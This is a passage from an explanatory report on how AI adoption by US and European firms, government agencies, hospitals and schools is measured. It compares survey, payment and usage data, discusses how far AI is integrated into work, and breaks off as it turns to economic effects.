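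In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo caused alarm with a chart, also based on the narrow question, that seemed to show AI use among firms with 250 or more employees falling from around 14 percent to 12. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later. Under the wider question, the rate for these firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. The 2025 dip may have been a real decline in the use of AI in production, or it may have been chance, but large companies were not giving up on AI.

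Changes from one release to the next can also mislead, because the Bureau surveys different panels of firms for consecutive releases. The national rate fell from 18.9 percent in late January 2026 to 17.5 percent in early February, but the February panel's own rate had risen slightly, from 17.3 percent in November. Each of the six panels answered three times between November 2025 and July 2026, and each reported a higher rate every time it was surveyed again. Comparing a release with the one twelve weeks earlier, which covers the same panel, is therefore safer than comparing it with the previous one.

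Adoption also sped up during 2026. The rate rose 2.5 points in the twenty weeks to early April and 4.8 points in the next twenty-six. Firms had roughly predicted this. The Bureau also asks them whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and Goldschlag found that under the old question their answers predicted later use well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that around the turn of the year 22 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The actual rate from mid-May to mid-July was between 20.6 and 21.7 percent.

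### "Super Intelligence"

Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents and communications. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), so for now both names refer to the same thing.

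The Census Bureau changed its questionnaire three weeks later. Since 19 October it has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The earlier question, as Willison quotes it, gave technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition as examples. The new one instead lists uses, including data analysis, marketing, customer service and pricing.

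The share of firms answering yes hardly changed. It was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old name, and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two. Comparing each panel with its own previous answers gives a clearer test. The first panel to see the new question rose from 21.8 percent in the summer to 24.2 percent, and the second rose from 22.4 to 25.0 percent. These gains are at least as large as any panel's twelve-week gain earlier in the year, so the new name doesn't seem to have discouraged AI users from answering yes.

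More firms now say they do not know whether they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share at 13.9 percent, compared with 10 to 11 percent in Allen's figures for late 2025, and adds that nobody has established a link to the renaming. The unfamiliar term is a plausible cause, since respondents who had answered a question about AI in July may have wondered whether "Super Intelligence" meant something more advanced. But the new examples could also have raised the share, by making people think of software elsewhere in the company that they know little about. The Bureau changed the name and the examples together, so the published results can't be used to separate their effects.

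If the share of firms answering yes held steady while "do not know" rose by about three points, most of the additional uncertain answers must have replaced a no. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the adoption rate rises from about 27.5 to 29 percent, but at least half of that increase comes from firms becoming less sure, not from more firms using AI.

The Bureau could measure the effect of the new wording by giving half of a panel the old version and half the new. Bick and colleagues used a similar split to test the sequence of their questions. Such an experiment is difficult under an order that requires agencies to stop using the words "Artificial Intelligence". The order also calls for proposed legislation to define Super Intelligence, and a new legal definition could change what the question covers as well as the term it uses.

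### Firms that pay for AI

Ramp counts payments, so its figures don't depend on how respondents interpret a survey question. Its data cover more than 85,000 US businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp counts a business as an adopter in a given month if it paid any amount for an AI product or service.

This method misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and anything a company buys without going through Ramp. For example, it doesn't count a firm where everyone uses the free version of Gemini. It can also count a firm that has stopped using AI but forgotten to cancel a subscription. Missing firms that use AI is probably the more common error, since most people who use chatbots don't pay for them.

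Ramp's method should therefore undercount AI users, but its rate is more than twice the Census Bureau's. The most likely reason is that Ramp's customers are unusual, since a company that has moved its spending onto a software platform is probably quicker than most to try other new software. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, overlooks this when it concludes that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, which is true of the businesses in Ramp's data but not necessarily of businesses in general.

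The two sources also rank industries differently. Information companies and finance have high rates in both. In Ramp's data, manufacturing comes next, followed by retail and then health care. In the BTOS, health care is above the national average, at 27.6 percent in early October 2026, whereas retail was at about 14 percent in the spring and manufacturing at about 12 percent in late 2025. This may be because medical practices get AI as part of their records software, which Ramp's data don't capture, or because the manufacturers among Ramp's customers are more technical than most. A ministry deciding which industries need help with adoption would choose differently depending on the source.

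Payment data are better for tracking changes in the market because they show which suppliers firms buy from. The FRED Blog reports that the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI stopped growing in late 2025 and that by October 2026 more of them were paying Anthropic. These shares overlap because a business can pay both.

### What executives and managers report

The highest estimates come from surveys of executives. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU). Their answers imply that 78 percent of the labour force works at firms that have adopted some form of AI, and 54 percent at firms that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms use AI, based on a survey of executives in the United States, Britain,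 Germany and Australia.

The figure is higher still in the consulting firm McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. According to Benaich, 1,719 people in 97 countries answered, and 36 percent of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for the overrepresentation of some countries but not of large companies. The result therefore describes the respondents' organisations and isn't an estimate for firms in general. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it advises companies on AI.

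| Source | What the percentage counts | Period | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | US employers that used AI in the last two weeks | to 4 October 2026 | 24.6 |
| Ramp | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9 |
| RPS | US workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41 |
| SBU, language models | US workers whose firm uses them | November 2025 | 54 |
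| SBU, any AI | US workers whose firm uses any listed technology | November 2025 | 78 |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | nearly 90 |

### Counting firms or counting jobs

According to Allen, the most important cause of these differences is what each survey counts and whom it samples. The published BTOS rate is firm-weighted, so every firm counts equally, while the published SBU rate is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees. Fifty-seven percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, but most Americans work for large firms. If large firms are more likely to use AI, the employment-weighted rate will be higher even when both rates are calculated from the same answers.

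Let a be the adoption rate in a size class, f the class's share of all firms and e its share of all jobs. The two rates are then

firm-weighted rate = sum of (f × a) over all classes

employment-weighted rate = sum of (e × a) over all classes

The next table applies both formulas to the BTOS rates for October 2026. The shares of firms and jobs come from Allen, and the adoption rates come from Willison's chart. The rate for the smallest firms, about 23 percent, is an average.

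| Employees | Share of firms (%) | Share of jobs (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0 | 26.6 | 23 | 21.8 | 6.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 27.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 33.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40.7 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | 100 | 100 | | about 23 | about 34 |

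The same answers therefore mean that 23 percent of firms use AI, and that those firms have 34 percent of the jobs. The first figure is slightly below the 24.6 percent in the latest survey with the old name because Willison's rates are averages over six surveys. Firms with 250 or more employees add less than half a percentage point to the firm-weighted rate but almost 23 points to the employment-weighted rate. If all of them had adopted AI by October, the firm-weighted rate would have been only half a point higher, but the employment-weighted rate would have doubled to 68 percent. A government worried about jobs would miss most of that change if it watched only the published BTOS rate.

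The calculation treats all firms with 250 or more employees alike, although a firm with 50,000 employees is more likely to use AI than one with 300. Census researchers can weight each firm by its actual size. For November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, a ratio of nearly 1.8. If that ratio still held in October 2026, the employment-weighted rate would be a little above 40 percent instead of 34.

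The smallest firms don't fit the pattern. In October, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees reported using AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine and 22.1 percent of those with ten to nineteen. Young firms are often small, and many of them use AI. The person who answers the survey for a three-person business also knows what everyone in it does, and an owner who uses ChatGPT for price quotes and invoices has reason to say the business uses AI.

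### What weighting leaves unexplained

For late 2025, the BTOS estimate was 18 percent and the SBU estimate was 78 percent. Weighting the BTOS by employment raises its estimate to 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the 60-point gap. Allen's note came out in early April 2026, three weeks before the Census Bureau published its first results from the questions behind the 32 percent figure. The later evidence suggests that weighting explains less of the gap, and the other causes more, than Allen implied.

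No choice of weights could close the gap, because a weighted average cannot be higher than the highest rate that goes into it, and by October 2026 the BTOS rate for the largest size class was still only 41 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds employment-weighted rates of 60 to 70 percent even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the industries where AI use is most common. The SBU's 78 percent for the whole economy and McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten are both higher than that.

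Part of the remaining difference arises because respondents have different technologies in mind. The SBU's rate is 78 percent when it includes robots and the other technologies on its list, but 54 percent for language models alone. The list may also prompt executives to report equipment that they would not have thought of as AI. The BTOS question gives a few examples in brackets and asks only about use in the last two weeks.

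A larger part probably comes from what respondents think it means for a *business* to use AI. In the November 2025 RPS, 35 percent of American workers said they had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. Suppose each employee of a 250-person firm independently had only a 5 percent chance of using AI in a given week. The chance that nobody there used it that week would be 0.95^250, or about three in a million. Real workplaces are less random than this, since some forbid AI and some have little use for it, but large firms with no AI users must be rare. Yet more than half of large firms did not answer yes to the BTOS in October 2026. Many respondents are evidently applying a higher standard than "somebody here used a chatbot". Allen similarly suggests that respondents may have learned to report only substantial use after years of answering a narrow question.

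Executives may apply a lower standard for what counts as using AI. In the SBU, 35 percent of respondents used AI for no more than an hour a week, and another 29 percent used it for between one and five hours. A chief executive who drafts a few letters with ChatGPT could correctly say, under the loose definition, that the company uses AI, even if the company uses it very little.

The same problem appears when the BTOS is compared with the RPS. According to the BTOS, 32 percent of jobs around the end of 2025 were at firms that used AI. If half the people at those firms used it themselves, that would be 16 percent of workers. The RPS found 35 percent, so the other 19 percent would have to work at places that did not report using AI or that the BTOS doesn't cover. Government offices and the self-employed could account for some of them, but hardly all. Either many employees use AI without the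 person answering the BTOS for their firm counting it, or the RPS overstates use, as an online survey might.

Some respondents may not know whether their firm uses AI, which could explain some of this. Counting every "do not know" answer in late 2025 as AI use would have raised the rate to only about 28 percent, but others may have answered no without being sure. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found that a good deal of AI use took place without managers' knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that such "shadow AI" still explains much, because executives in the SBU report so much use. But different people answer the BTOS, which weakens this argument. The SBU answers suggest that executives know about AI use, but they are little evidence that a payroll manager who fills in the BTOS does.

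Senior leaders are under pressure to report AI use, which probably raises the executives' figures. Allen suggests that soon after ChatGPT's release, firms instead had reason to play down AI use while they worked out the security risks. Such a shift would make adoption appear to grow even if firms' actual use stayed the same. Researchers could test for this by comparing executives' answers with their companies' payment records.

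For most purposes, the BTOS remains the best guide to how many US businesses use AI, and Allen recommends it for that. Its estimate is best read as the share of firms whose respondent regards AI as part of the business. Allen reasonably treats the SBU's 78 percent as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI at work, which is different from the share who use it.

### European firms

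The European Union's figures come from surveys that use the same questions in every member state and cover firms with ten or more employees. In 2025, 20 percent of these firms used AI, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to the Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Almost all of this growth came after 2023. The rate was 8.1 percent that year, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), and 13.48 percent in 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *cyprus firms slow to adopt ai despite steady improvement* (2025).

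These figures appear to put Europe ahead of the United States, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the wording of the American question. In 2023 the European rate was more than twice the 3.7 percent that the BTOS found that September. In 2025 it was ten points above the BTOS rate for September but less than three points above the rate for November, after the Census Bureau had widened its question. The European definition is broad. It includes software that analyses text, which is the most common use at 11.8 percent of firms, and software that turns speech into text, which 7.2 percent use. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees matters less than one might expect, because the smallest American firms now use AI about as often as the average firm.

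Comparisons within Europe are safer, and they show that countries differ much more in firms' use of AI than in individuals' use. Denmark had the highest business rate in 2025, at 42.0 percent, and Romania the lowest, at 5.2 percent, a ratio of eight to one. The same two countries had the highest and lowest rates of individual use of generative AI, but the ratio was only 2.7 to one. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the business figures cover more kinds of AI and leave out the smallest firms. Still, we would expect this contrast if people can start using a chatbot on their own almost anywhere, while firms also need money, skills and suitable data. The gap between Danish and Romanian firms also widened, as Denmark's rate rose by 14.5 percentage points in a single year, nearly three times Romania's entire rate.

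## How far AI is built into the work of firms and public institutions

In Denmark, 42 percent of firms tell Eurostat that they use AI. A firm with a system that reads and pays every invoice counts the same in that figure as a firm where one manager transcribes meetings with an app. The two firms differ in integration, the extent to which an organisation has arranged its regular work around AI.

Studies often record too little to distinguish firms that use AI in different ways. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which proposes a new classification of AI use in organisations, tabulates what earlier research recorded. One study of Canadian firms recorded only whether each had adopted AI. French and Danish surveys also recorded which business functions used it, but not what the firms wanted it to achieve.

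### Signs of integration

An outsider can use several signs to judge how far AI is built into an organisation's work. The number of business functions that use AI, such as marketing, accounts and customer service, shows how broadly it has spread. Tasks that AI carries out from start to finish show depth, because staff no longer do them. A connection to the organisation's own data and software lets AI work directly on orders or patient records instead of on what an employee pastes into a chat window. New job descriptions and written procedures show that managers are planning around AI, and spending on training and data shows how much they will pay for it.

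Any one of these signs can mislead. A company can run a training course that changes nothing, or mention AI in a job advertisement because its competitors do. The signs can also conflict, as they would for two hypothetical insurers with 1,000 employees each. One has bought every employee a chatbot licence. The other has automated small claims with a system that reads the form, checks the policy in the company's database, pays valid claims and passes doubtful ones to a clerk.

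| Sign | Licences for everyone | Automated small claims |
|---|---|---|
| Business functions using AI | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Tasks handed over whole | None | 2,000 small claims a week |
| Connected to the firm's own data and software | No | Yes |
| Changed jobs and procedures | None | Throughout the claims department |
| Spending beyond the AI itself | A one-hour course | Corrected policy records, retrained clerks |
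| Employees who use AI in a given week | 600 | 30 |

If 60 percent of employees at one insurer used AI, mainly to help write emails, and 3 percent did at another that used it to process claims, a survey of employees would put the first far ahead. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) would count each insurer as one firm using AI. Neither measure would show that the second had integrated AI into its work, while the first had mostly distributed it to staff. If their AI suppliers shut down for a week, staff at the first would write emails a little more slowly, but the second would have 2,000 unpaid claims and too few clerks to handle them.

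The second insurer's integration is narrow, though. If claims take up a tenth of its working hours, the other nine tenths are unchanged. A single score would hide this, so it is better to report breadth and depth separately.

Companies that buy AI licences for their staff use them in very different ways. *How Organizations Use AI* (Tambe and Weeratunga, 2026) links records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations, to workers' roles and the tasks in their messages. Its sample of workers six months after adoption covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. People in many functions and at all levels of seniority used ChatGPT Enterprise, and early-career workers used it especially heavily. But firms differed widely in how fast and how broadly they adopted it, and Tambe and Weeratunga conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their workflows.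 Both list OpenAI as an affiliation, which makes this somewhat unflattering conclusion more believable.

Stricter definitions of adoption produce lower rates. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) applies a rubric to these companies and finds that adoption has more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022, with technology companies well ahead of the rest. If the rate is now somewhat over 20 percent, it is about half the share of firms with 250 or more employees that answered yes to the BTOS in October 2026. S&P 500 companies are much bigger than most firms in that group and should be ahead of them, so the rubric is probably stricter than the Census question.

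### What American firms have changed

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and five co-authors, provides the fullest evidence on integration. It uses extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The questions covered 15 business functions and changes such as training, new workflows and investment in technology.

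The U.S. Census Bureau had asked a first set of extra questions two years earlier. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (BTOS) (2025), the new set added business functions beyond production and, for the first time, employees' own use of AI. The new questions went through two rounds of testing with respondents. About 117,000 businesses answered, but the low response rate leaves the same room for bias as in the main BTOS.

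Of the 18 percent of firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of adopters), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). The least common were production, distribution and sourcing, so AI has gone mostly into office work, even at firms that make or transport goods.

The count of functions is easy to misread because most American firms are tiny. A plumber with two employees may not have an IT function, so three functions could be most of that business. A firm this small may also report using AI for strategy because the owner asked a chatbot whether to raise prices. Three functions would be a much smaller share of a company with 5,000 employees and separate departments.

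Among AI-using firms, 66 percent used it only to assist with tasks that employees already did. Tabarrok, working from the same survey, reports that 44 percent of AI-using firms said it supplemented an employee's work, 10 percent that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent that it introduced a new task. The 66 and 44 percent figures probably have different denominators, which would explain why they look inconsistent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* adds that 91 percent of firms used AI to assist with tasks, alone or alongside other effects. If 44 percent of all AI-using firms equals 91 percent of those that reported any effect on tasks, then only about 48 percent of AI-using firms reported an effect.

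Tabarrok also gives the most direct figures on integration, which show how adopters changed their businesses to use AI. Sixty-four percent changed nothing, 15 percent trained existing staff, 15 percent built new workflows and just over 1 percent hired anyone with AI skills. The table converts these shares into numbers of firms.

| Out of every 1,000 US firms, around the end of 2025 | Firms |
|---|---|
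| Used AI in at least one business function | 180 |
| Used it in four or more functions | 77 |
| Trained existing staff for it | 27 |
| Built new workflows for it | 27 |
| Had AI perform a task that an employee used to do | 18 |
| Had AI take over a large number of such tasks | about 1 |

Judging by the signs of integration, roughly 3 percent of American firms had rearranged work around AI, about a sixth of the share that used it. The true share with AI built into their work could be higher, since a firm might connect AI to its accounting software without thinking of that as a new workflow, and a start-up that has used AI since its first day has no earlier workflow to change.

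Among firms where AI had replaced tasks, it seems to have replaced more of them than before. Tabarrok reports that the share of these firms saying AI took over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 percent in the first survey to 7.1 percent in the second, and the share saying "a moderate number" rose from 13 to 22 percent. The other 71 percent in the second survey said a small number. The comparison is shaky because the Bureau made minor changes to the question about tasks and also widened its definition of AI use, so the later group includes many kinds of firm that the earlier one left out. The first survey may also have included few firms where AI had replaced tasks, since only about 5 percent of businesses reported using AI in early 2024.

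In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that AI adoption was already widespread but shallow. Bick and colleagues found the same among workers.

### Reasons for not adopting AI

The Census Bureau also asked businesses why they did not use AI. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*, from the state's Department of Commerce, gives the results for North Carolina, where firms' answers to the other questions were close to the national average. Of the businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 63 percent said it was not applicable to them. About 22 percent said they lacked knowledge of it, and the same share had concerns about privacy or security. Only 7 percent mentioned cost, and 6 percent mentioned a shortage of skilled workers.

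A firm that answers "not applicable" when asked about AI may not know what AI can do. A roofer who gives this answer may be right that no chatbot can lay tiles, but may never have considered that one could draft quotes. The answer doesn't show whether the firm looked into AI and rejected it or never looked into it at all.

European firms give very different reasons for not adopting AI. In 2025, 70 percent of EU firms that had considered AI but not adopted it cited a lack of expertise, 54 percent unclear legal consequences and 53 percent worries about data protection, up from 49 percent the year before. These figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis of Eurostat data by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

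Stricter European law may account for some of the contrast, but the two sets of figures also cover different firms. Eurostat's cover firms with at least ten employees that seriously considered AI and decided against it. This leaves out firms that see no use for AI, which gave most of the answers in North Carolina. A lack of relevance seems to keep firms from considering AI, while a lack of expertise and legal concerns stop many of those that do consider it.

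*From the firm- to the application-level* cites a French study by Lo Turco and Sterlacchini in which firms were more likely to adopt AI for the first time in 2020 if, in 2018, they already had data security systems, trained staff in computing and collected customer information through their websites. A firm that already has good records may need little new spending to integrate AI, so its budget for the year it does so would understate how well prepared it was.

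### Automation in business traffic to Claude

A business that builds Claude into its own software through Anthropic's API has to write and maintain the program that sends the requests, so this traffic is usually closer to integration than an employee's chats are. In their September 2025 report, Appel and colleagues had a model sort samples of API records and chats by how the user and Claude divided the work. They counted an exchange as automation if the user handed over a task with little back-and-forth, or gave only the feedback Claude needed to finish it. They counted it as augmentation if the user learned something, worked with Claude to improve something or asked Claude to check their work.

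Automation made up 77 percent of business use through the API, compared with about 50 percent on Claude's website and apps. Part of this difference comes from how an API works, since a program that sends 1,000 customer emails for sorting can't hold a conversation about them. The label also describes only the exchange with Claude. If the program asks Claude to draft 1,000 replies, all 1,000 requests count as automation, even if a clerk reads and corrects every draft before sending it. The 77 percent is therefore a share of requests, and the share of tasks that businesses hand over entirely must be smaller.

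Appel and colleagues found that the tasks businesses most often used Claude for tended to cost more than the rarer ones, so price did not seem to be the main constraint. Access to information mattered more. To plan a sale to a long-standing customer, Claude needs the history of the account, which may be scattered across old emails, a sales database and one employee's memory. They suggest that some firms will have to modernise their data at considerable cost before they can use AI for complex work. In North Carolina, too, few businesses mentioned cost, though most of those businesses had not yet considered what their data would need.

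Automation was still dominant in November 2025. Office and administrative work, such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling, made up 13 percent of API records, up three percentage points from August, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report. Coding and related tasks accounted for 46 percent, and correcting software errors alone for one record in ten, so the traffic reflects above all how programmers use AI. The ten most common tasks made up 32 percent of the total.

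The automation share then fell sharply. In its report on February 2026, Anthropic (2026) notes both the fall and a surge in traffic from Claude Code, its tool for programmers, which splits coding work into many small API calls. The surge could explain the fall. Suppose 77 of 100 sampled records count as automation. If Claude Code adds another 100 records, and half of those count as automation, the share drops to about 64 percent, even if no business has taken any tasks back from AI. Anthropic doesn't test this explanation. Until it publishes the share with and without Claude Code, the fall is poor evidence that businesses are automating less.

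The API data cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they miss firms that use other companies' models or get Claude through another supplier. They count requests rather than firms, so a few heavy users can dominate them, as with token totals. Some customers are software companies that serve other businesses, and the records don't show how many businesses use those products. API traffic is a good source on how the most advanced users apply AI, but it can't show what share of firms have automated anything.

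### Agents in regular use

An agent is a stronger sign of integration than a chatbot, provided the organisation relies on it. In a pilot, staff try an agent on selected cases and can stop using it without consequences. An agent is in production when it works on live cases as they arrive and somebody would have to take over its work if it stopped.

Surveys of managers suggest that pilots outnumbered production systems in 2025. In McKinsey's survey that summer, 23 percent of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent were experimenting with one. No more than 10 percent were scaling up agents in any single business function. These shares were surely lower among ordinary firms, which McKinsey's surveys underrepresent.

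Usage records from 2026 show more delegation. Anthropic found that two groups of automated workflows had at least doubled their share of its API traffic in the three months to February. One group does sales work, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other monitors financial markets and proposes investments. Businesses run such jobs repeatedly, so they look more like regular operations than trials. But their shares are still small, and some of this use may not be by businesses. In a later report, Anthropic found that designing AI agents and automated trading were among the Claude Code topics that grew most at weekends, when hobbyists have time.

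According to the same report, most people used Claude in conversations a year earlier, but sessions now increasingly consist of long jobs for agents. People writing a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, typically went through 13 rounds of exchange with Claude, while the typical Claude Code session for the same kind of writing contained one human instruction. On a scale of autonomy from 1 to 5, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork sessions. About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task, and the rest came from a different mix of work.

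These figures show that many people now hand AI whole tasks, but not how many firms depend on it, because a session looks the same whether the user is testing an idea or running the payroll. A survey could measure dependence by asking each firm how many cases its AI agents completed last month, how many of those a person checked, and who would do the work if the agents stopped. A firm with only a pilot would answer the last question by naming its current staff, because they are still doing the work.

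### Staff who use AI on their own

Employees can use AI at work before their employer adopts it. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of German firms that found AI in use at between a tenth and a quarter of establishments. The paper's own survey of nearly 10,000 German employees, from the second half of 2024, found that 64 percent used AI tools at work and 20 percent used them frequently.

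The survey asked each user to name their most important AI application and say whether their employer had introduced it. About a third said it had, or roughly 21 percent of all employees, which is close to the upper end of the figures from firms. Another 43 percent of employees mainly used something they had found for themselves. The gap between surveys of firms and surveys of workers, which is hard to explain in the American data, therefore nearly disappears in Germany when only tools introduced by employers are counted. The match may be partly coincidence, since one set of figures counts establishments and the other counts people.

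When staff use a tool their employer did not introduce, such as a free chatbot, the employer may approve of it, have said nothing about it, or have banned it. The German survey doesn't separate these cases, so 43 percent is an upper limit on unapproved use of a main tool, and probably well above the true share. The survey also defines AI broadly, including tools for processing speech and images. One in ten of the roughly 98,000 people sampled completed the interview, so the result depends on weighting to correct for nonresponse.

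Employees whose employer had introduced AI used it more often, received more training and reported larger productivity gains, but were also supervised more by AI. Formal introduction did not increase the number of users. Arntz and colleagues conclude that employees spread AI widely on their own, while employers determine how far it is built into the work. The claim about employers is plausible but unproven, because employers probably introduce AI first in the jobs where it is most useful, and people in those jobs would use it heavily anyway.

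American and Canadian data show the same two routes. In the Census survey, workers used AI for their tasks at 23 percent of firms, and 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Some firms had AI in a function but no workers using it for tasks, so the share with use by workers alone must be more than 5 percent. In a Bank of Canada (2026) survey of 314 business leaders, 70 percent used AI themselves in a typical week, but more than half of their firms used it infrequently or did not use it and had no plans to within a year.

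### Why rules slow institutions more than their staff

The gap between personal and approved use should be widest in public institutions, because they face more purchasing rules. For example, a teacher can paste a pupil's essay into a free chatbot right away, but a school district that wants software to give feedback on essays has to find money in an annual budget, invite bids, check how the supplier stores pupils' work, negotiate a contract and perhaps win a school board vote.

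Privacy law applies both to AI tools that an institution adopts and to those its staff use through personal accounts. An American hospital must have a contract on the handling of patient data before it gives a supplier access to medical records, and federal agencies generally need a security authorisation for the cloud services they use. Lawyers and security staff can hold up a project until they are satisfied. A doctor who types a patient's details into a personal account may be breaking the same privacy rules, but nobody reviews that decision beforehand, and most likely nobody learns of it.

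Liability can likewise delay the formal adoption of AI without preventing its informal use. A hospital that installs a system to read scans takes responsibility for choosing, testing and monitoring it, and a patient whose tumour the system misses can sue over any of these. If a doctor consults a chatbot about a scan, the file contains only the doctor's conclusion. The hospital may still have to pay for a mistake, but its lawyers had no chance to delay the chatbot's use.

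The European survey supports this account for businesses, since about half of the firms that rejected AI blamed legal uncertainty or data protection. Banning staff use may reduce the AI use an institution records without much reducing actual use, because it gives employees a reason to use private phones and not tell anyone. Approved tools can be safer because the contract can bar the supplier from keeping the data, and slow approval leaves staff without that protection for longer.

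### Government departments

The BTOS leaves out government offices, so the main American source on government use of AI is the inventory of AI uses that each federal agency publishes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the inventories of 11 agencies in a 2025 report. The agencies listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282, or from 6 to 25 percent of the total.

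An inventory is better than a survey for studying integration because it lists particular systems and each one's stage of development, so readers can separate plans and pilots from systems in operation. But each system is one entry regardless of how many people use it, so a chatbot for 50,000 civil servants counts the same as a program that three analysts use to sort complaints. Agencies may also have become more thorough in listing systems they already had, which would exaggerate the growth. Inventories also leave out unofficial use, such as an official drafting a memo with a personal ChatGPT account.

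Governments' AI strategies are easier to find than measurements of how much they use AI. North Carolina has a roadmap for AI in government, which follows a September 2025 executive order that created a council to advise on strategy, policy and training. *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies* (Breeden, 2026) describes government leaders as testing the everyday uses that Census data show in private firms. Roadmaps and tests are signs of intention, but to measure integration, a government would have to report how many benefit claims, permits or tax queries its AI systems handled, and in how many of these a person made the decision.

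### Hospitals and doctors

AI use among American health care and social assistance businesses rose from 18.1 percent in November 2025 to 27.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's tabulation of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). This 9.5-point increase was larger than the 7.3-point increase for all firms. But the rate is a poor measure of AI use in hospitals, because it counts every firm equally regardless of size and the sector also includes dentists and services such as child care. Government-owned hospitals are presumably not included.

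The better measure for hospitals is the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey, which the federal health department analyses. In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic patient records, up from 66 percent in 2023. These systems estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or miss an appointment. A hospital counts only if the AI is connected to its patient records, which is one of the main signs of integration. The figure does not show whether hospitals use generative AI or whether nurses act on the warnings.

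Doctors took up AI much faster than hospitals over the same period. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of physicians using some form of AI in their work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. That is a gain of 28 points, compared with five for hospitals, which had less room to grow. The comparison is rough because the hospital and physician surveys cover different technologies and many doctors don't work in hospitals. Still, it is consistent with the idea that individuals can adopt AI before their institutions do.

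Slow purchasing may also help explain the low AI use that Bick and colleagues found among practical nurses and medical secretaries. These staff work in systems that somebody else chose, so the only AI tools they can practically use may be those the hospital has approved. If so, a hospital's delays hold them back more than they do doctors.

### Schools and universities

Teachers have more freedom in how they prepare their work, and they use AI much more. The research organisation RAND found in 2025 that 53 percent of American teachers of English, mathematics and science used AI for school, as did 54 percent of students. Only 45 percent of principals said their school or district had any policy or guidance on it. Many teachers and students therefore had no rules on using AI, so calling their use "unapproved" would be misleading.

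Having an AI policy is weak evidence that a school has integrated AI, because even a page forbidding chatbots in examinations counts as a policy. Better evidence would be that the school has changed how it sets and marks homework, given teachers AI tools connected to the curriculum and pupils' records, or set aside time for training. National surveys seldom ask about these changes in enough detail to show how many schools have made them.

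The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed about 1,000 UK undergraduates in late 2024 and found that 92 percent used AI in some form, but only 36 percent had received help from their university in developing AI skills. Buying a chatbot licence for every student would now raise the share with approved access from zero to 100 percent in a day, but could hardly raise the share who use AI. A university will have integrated AI only when its courses and examinations are designed for students who have it.

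## Why economic effects lag behind adoption

A company that adopts AI becomes more productive only if AI makes some costly part of its work cheaper. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year, $10,000 of it on writing reports, and AI cuts the cost of a report by 30 percent. The firm saves $3,000, so it can produce the same output with 3 percent fewer resources. If reports took up only 1 percent of its spending, the same tool would save 0.3 percent, even if every employee used it.

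A similar rule holds for a whole economy:

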